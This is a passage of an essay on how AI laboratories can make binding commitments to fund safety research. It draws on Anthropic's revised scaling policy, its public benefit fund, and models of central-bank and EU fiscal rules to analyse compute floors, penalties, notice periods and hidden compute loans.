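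From the start, Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy and included an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace how the clause grew over two and a half years. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version covered any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 policy reverses the default, so Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It says it might pause in other cases but doesn't promise to.

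Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't keep. They also suggest Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what its rivals do, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

That suggestion seems right, because competition is a much weaker argument against a floor than against a pause. A pause stops capability research while rivals continue. Moving 5 units from capability research to safety research in the imaginary laboratory slows capability research by about 5 percent. A company could reasonably refuse a pause but accept a floor.

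The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to give its grades less weight, but readers can check for themselves how companies have changed their published policies.

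### A formula with a discretionary step

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and that the fund would receive another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the company hasn't disclosed the baseline and that the additional shares are at the board's discretion. Shareholders also have to approve the fund.

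The money could go to charities, to payments for particular groups of people or to helping workers whom AI displaces. This is a good example of a formula that leaves the last step undecided, although it isn't a safety budget and doesn't involve compute.

Suppose the company's value triples from the baseline. If each step is half of the baseline, the value has risen by four steps and the fund could receive another 8 percent. If each step is 50 percent on top of the previous one, the steps come at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline. The company has passed only two, so the fund could receive another 4 percent. If the board decides to add nothing, the fund stays at 5 percent.

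| Reading | Fund's shares when the value has tripled |
|---|---|
| Steps of half the baseline, board adds everything | 13% |
| Steps of 50 percent each, board adds everything | 9% |
| Board adds nothing | 5% |

Only the initial 5 percent works like a floor. Above it, the formula sets when the board considers adding shares, but the board decides whether to add them. The board may have sensible reasons for keeping that choice, since a high share price can collapse within months. But a high share price also makes it more expensive to give away another 2 percent of the company. At a valuation of $3 trillion, each step would cost $60 billion.

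Anthropic will own the fund completely, so a dispute between them could resemble one between two divisions of the same firm. By contrast, an independent foundation with a contractual right to the shares could go to court to enforce it. Anthropic says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, and those terms could give an outsider such a right.

A laboratory that copied this formula for compute might promise safety research 10 units, plus 2 more "at the committee's discretion" whenever the fleet grows by half. To make the formula binding, the laboratory should grant the 2 extra units automatically unless the board votes against them and publishes its reasons.

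### Putting a price on exceptions

Leaders may need to break a rule in a real emergency to avoid doing harm, but if they can make exceptions freely, the rule may not constrain them at all. Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, examines a compromise for central banks. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to override the banker if it accepts a penalty. In normal times overriding isn't worth the penalty, so the banker decides freely.

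Suppose the imaginary laboratory's leaders could take some of safety research's compute in any quarter. Each time they did, safety research would lose 4 units of value. Used elsewhere, the compute would be worth 3 units in each of nine ordinary quarters and 20 in a tenth, emergency quarter. Assume the leaders consider only their own gains and losses.

| Rule | When leaders take the compute | Net gain to the laboratory over ten quarters |
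|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | never | 0 |
| Free exceptions | every quarter | 7 |
| Exceptions at a price of 8, paid to safety research | only in the emergency | 16 |

Any price between 3 and 20 would have the same effect, so the board doesn't need to know the exact values. If emergencies were rarer, free exceptions would do much worse. With one emergency in 30 quarters, they would produce a net loss of 13.

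Leaders who break the commitment should compensate the safety team immediately, because a promise to return extra compute hours next year is another promise they can break. They could give the team cash to rent compute, or some of the new chips they had planned to use for capability research.

In Lohmann's model, the central banker can see when the government is about to override and gives way just enough to prevent it. Similarly, a laboratory's head of safety who knows that leaders are willing to pay 8 may lend them the compute for less. An official record with no overrides could therefore hide many concessions, so the laboratory should also publish voluntary loans of safety compute.

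Anthropic's second policy attached conditions to its escape clause, though none involved compute. To use the clause, the company would have had to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate. It rewrote the policy without ever invoking the clause. Karnofsky doubts that invoking it would have caused much public alarm, because the evidence of danger was too ambiguous. If he is right, the conditions would have deterred the company less than they appeared to.

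### How high a floor leaders will respect

*Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies governments that can break any spending rule if they accept a penalty, which has an upper limit. Under a condition on how needs vary, the best rule is a single limit on the deficit, with the largest possible penalty for any breach. The best rule leads to breaches only when the available penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare. If the rule has to enforce itself, the penalty is a temporary period in which the government overspends.

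In a laboratory with no outside enforcement, the floor would lapse for a few quarters after a breach and everyone would go back to lobbying. That prospect may not deter leaders much, so they should start with a floor that they will respect under pressure.

Suppose that leaders who broke the rule would cut safety research to 5 units and gain 1 for each unit they took, and that *V* is 2. In calm times the limit on their gain is 38, so they would keep any floor up to 43 units. In a race with a *d* of 0.7, the limit is about 4.7, so they would keep a floor of 9 units but break a floor of 10. Setting the floor at 9 instead of 10 gives up one unit but avoids losing five in the quarter when safety research may matter most. In practice *V* probably rises with the size of the promise, which would allow a somewhat higher floor.

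A penalty also works only if someone is willing to impose it. The European Union's rules allowed fines for eurozone countries that kept running large deficits. In November 2003, EU finance ministers voted to suspend the procedure that could have led to fines for France and Germany. Some of those ministers could expect to need the same leniency one day. A compute committee would be no stricter if all its members hoped to borrow compute from safety research.

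### Notice periods and expiry dates

Anthropic may publish a change to its policy on the day it takes effect. A notice period would make such changes less tempting, because leaders would have to wait for the gain while researchers who disliked the news could start leaving at once. With a notice period of *n* quarters, leaders will keep the rule as long as

*G* ≤ *d*^(1−*n*) × *V*/(1 − *d*).

Two quarters' notice raises the limit only from 19*V* to 21*V* when *d* is 0.95. When *d* is 0.7, the same notice roughly doubles the limit, from 2.3*V* to 4.8*V*, and a full year's notice raises it to 9.7*V*. Waiting is hardest for impatient leaders, who are also the most likely to break the promise.

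The notice period must also apply to changes to the notice period itself, or leaders will abolish it first and then break the commitment. The notice period would be far too slow in a real emergency, so the rule also needs an exception that carries a set penalty.

An expiry date has the opposite effect. Leaders have no reason to keep a self-enforcing promise in its last quarter, because they have nothing left to lose by breaking it. With four quarters to come, the most they can lose at a *d* of 0.95 is 3.5*V*, compared with 19*V* for a promise with no end date. If they expect to break it in the final quarter, they have even less reason to keep it in the quarter before.

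People may still refuse to accept a rule that lasts forever, and fixed review dates limit lobbying to the quarters when reviews are held. A laboratory can have a permanent rule and regular reviews if only the number is up for review. For example, the board could reconsider the 10 percent share every two years, with the old share continuing until a majority agrees on a new one. Without that default, leaders could end the rule just by delaying the review.

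### Keeping the letter of the rule

Leaders who can't risk openly breaking a rule may try to fake compliance. European governments have had both a motive and the accounting skill to do this. The EU's rules limit a country's annual deficit to 3 percent of national income. A government's debt should rise by roughly the amount of its deficit, and statisticians call any difference between the two a stock-flow adjustment. If a country reports a deficit of 2.9 percent but its debt rises by 4.9 percent of national income, the adjustment is 2 percentage points.

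Some adjustments are innocent, for example when a change in exchange rates makes foreign debt more expensive. But a government can also disguise spending by giving money to a failing state railway and recording it as a loan, which doesn't count towards the deficit even if the railway will never repay it.

Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006), in *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?*, found that the EU's rules led governments to use these adjustments to hide deficits, by keeping some of their borrowing out of the deficit figure. Governments did this especially for the part of the deficit that came from recessions, when a real cut would have been most painful.

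A laboratory can use the same trick with loans of compute. Suppose safety research receives its 10 units every quarter and "lends" 4 of them to capability research. Each quarterly report still shows a 10 percent share for safety research. After a year, capability research owes 16 units, or 40 percent of safety research's allocation for the year. Leaders may then be tempted to cancel the debt, as with any large carry-over.

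Given the European figures, the laboratory should publish the total hours it owes to safety research next to the quarterly share, just as governments report their debt along with their deficits. If the limit on carried-over hours, which is one quarter's share, also applies to these loans, the lending has to stop in the third quarter, when the total would pass 10.
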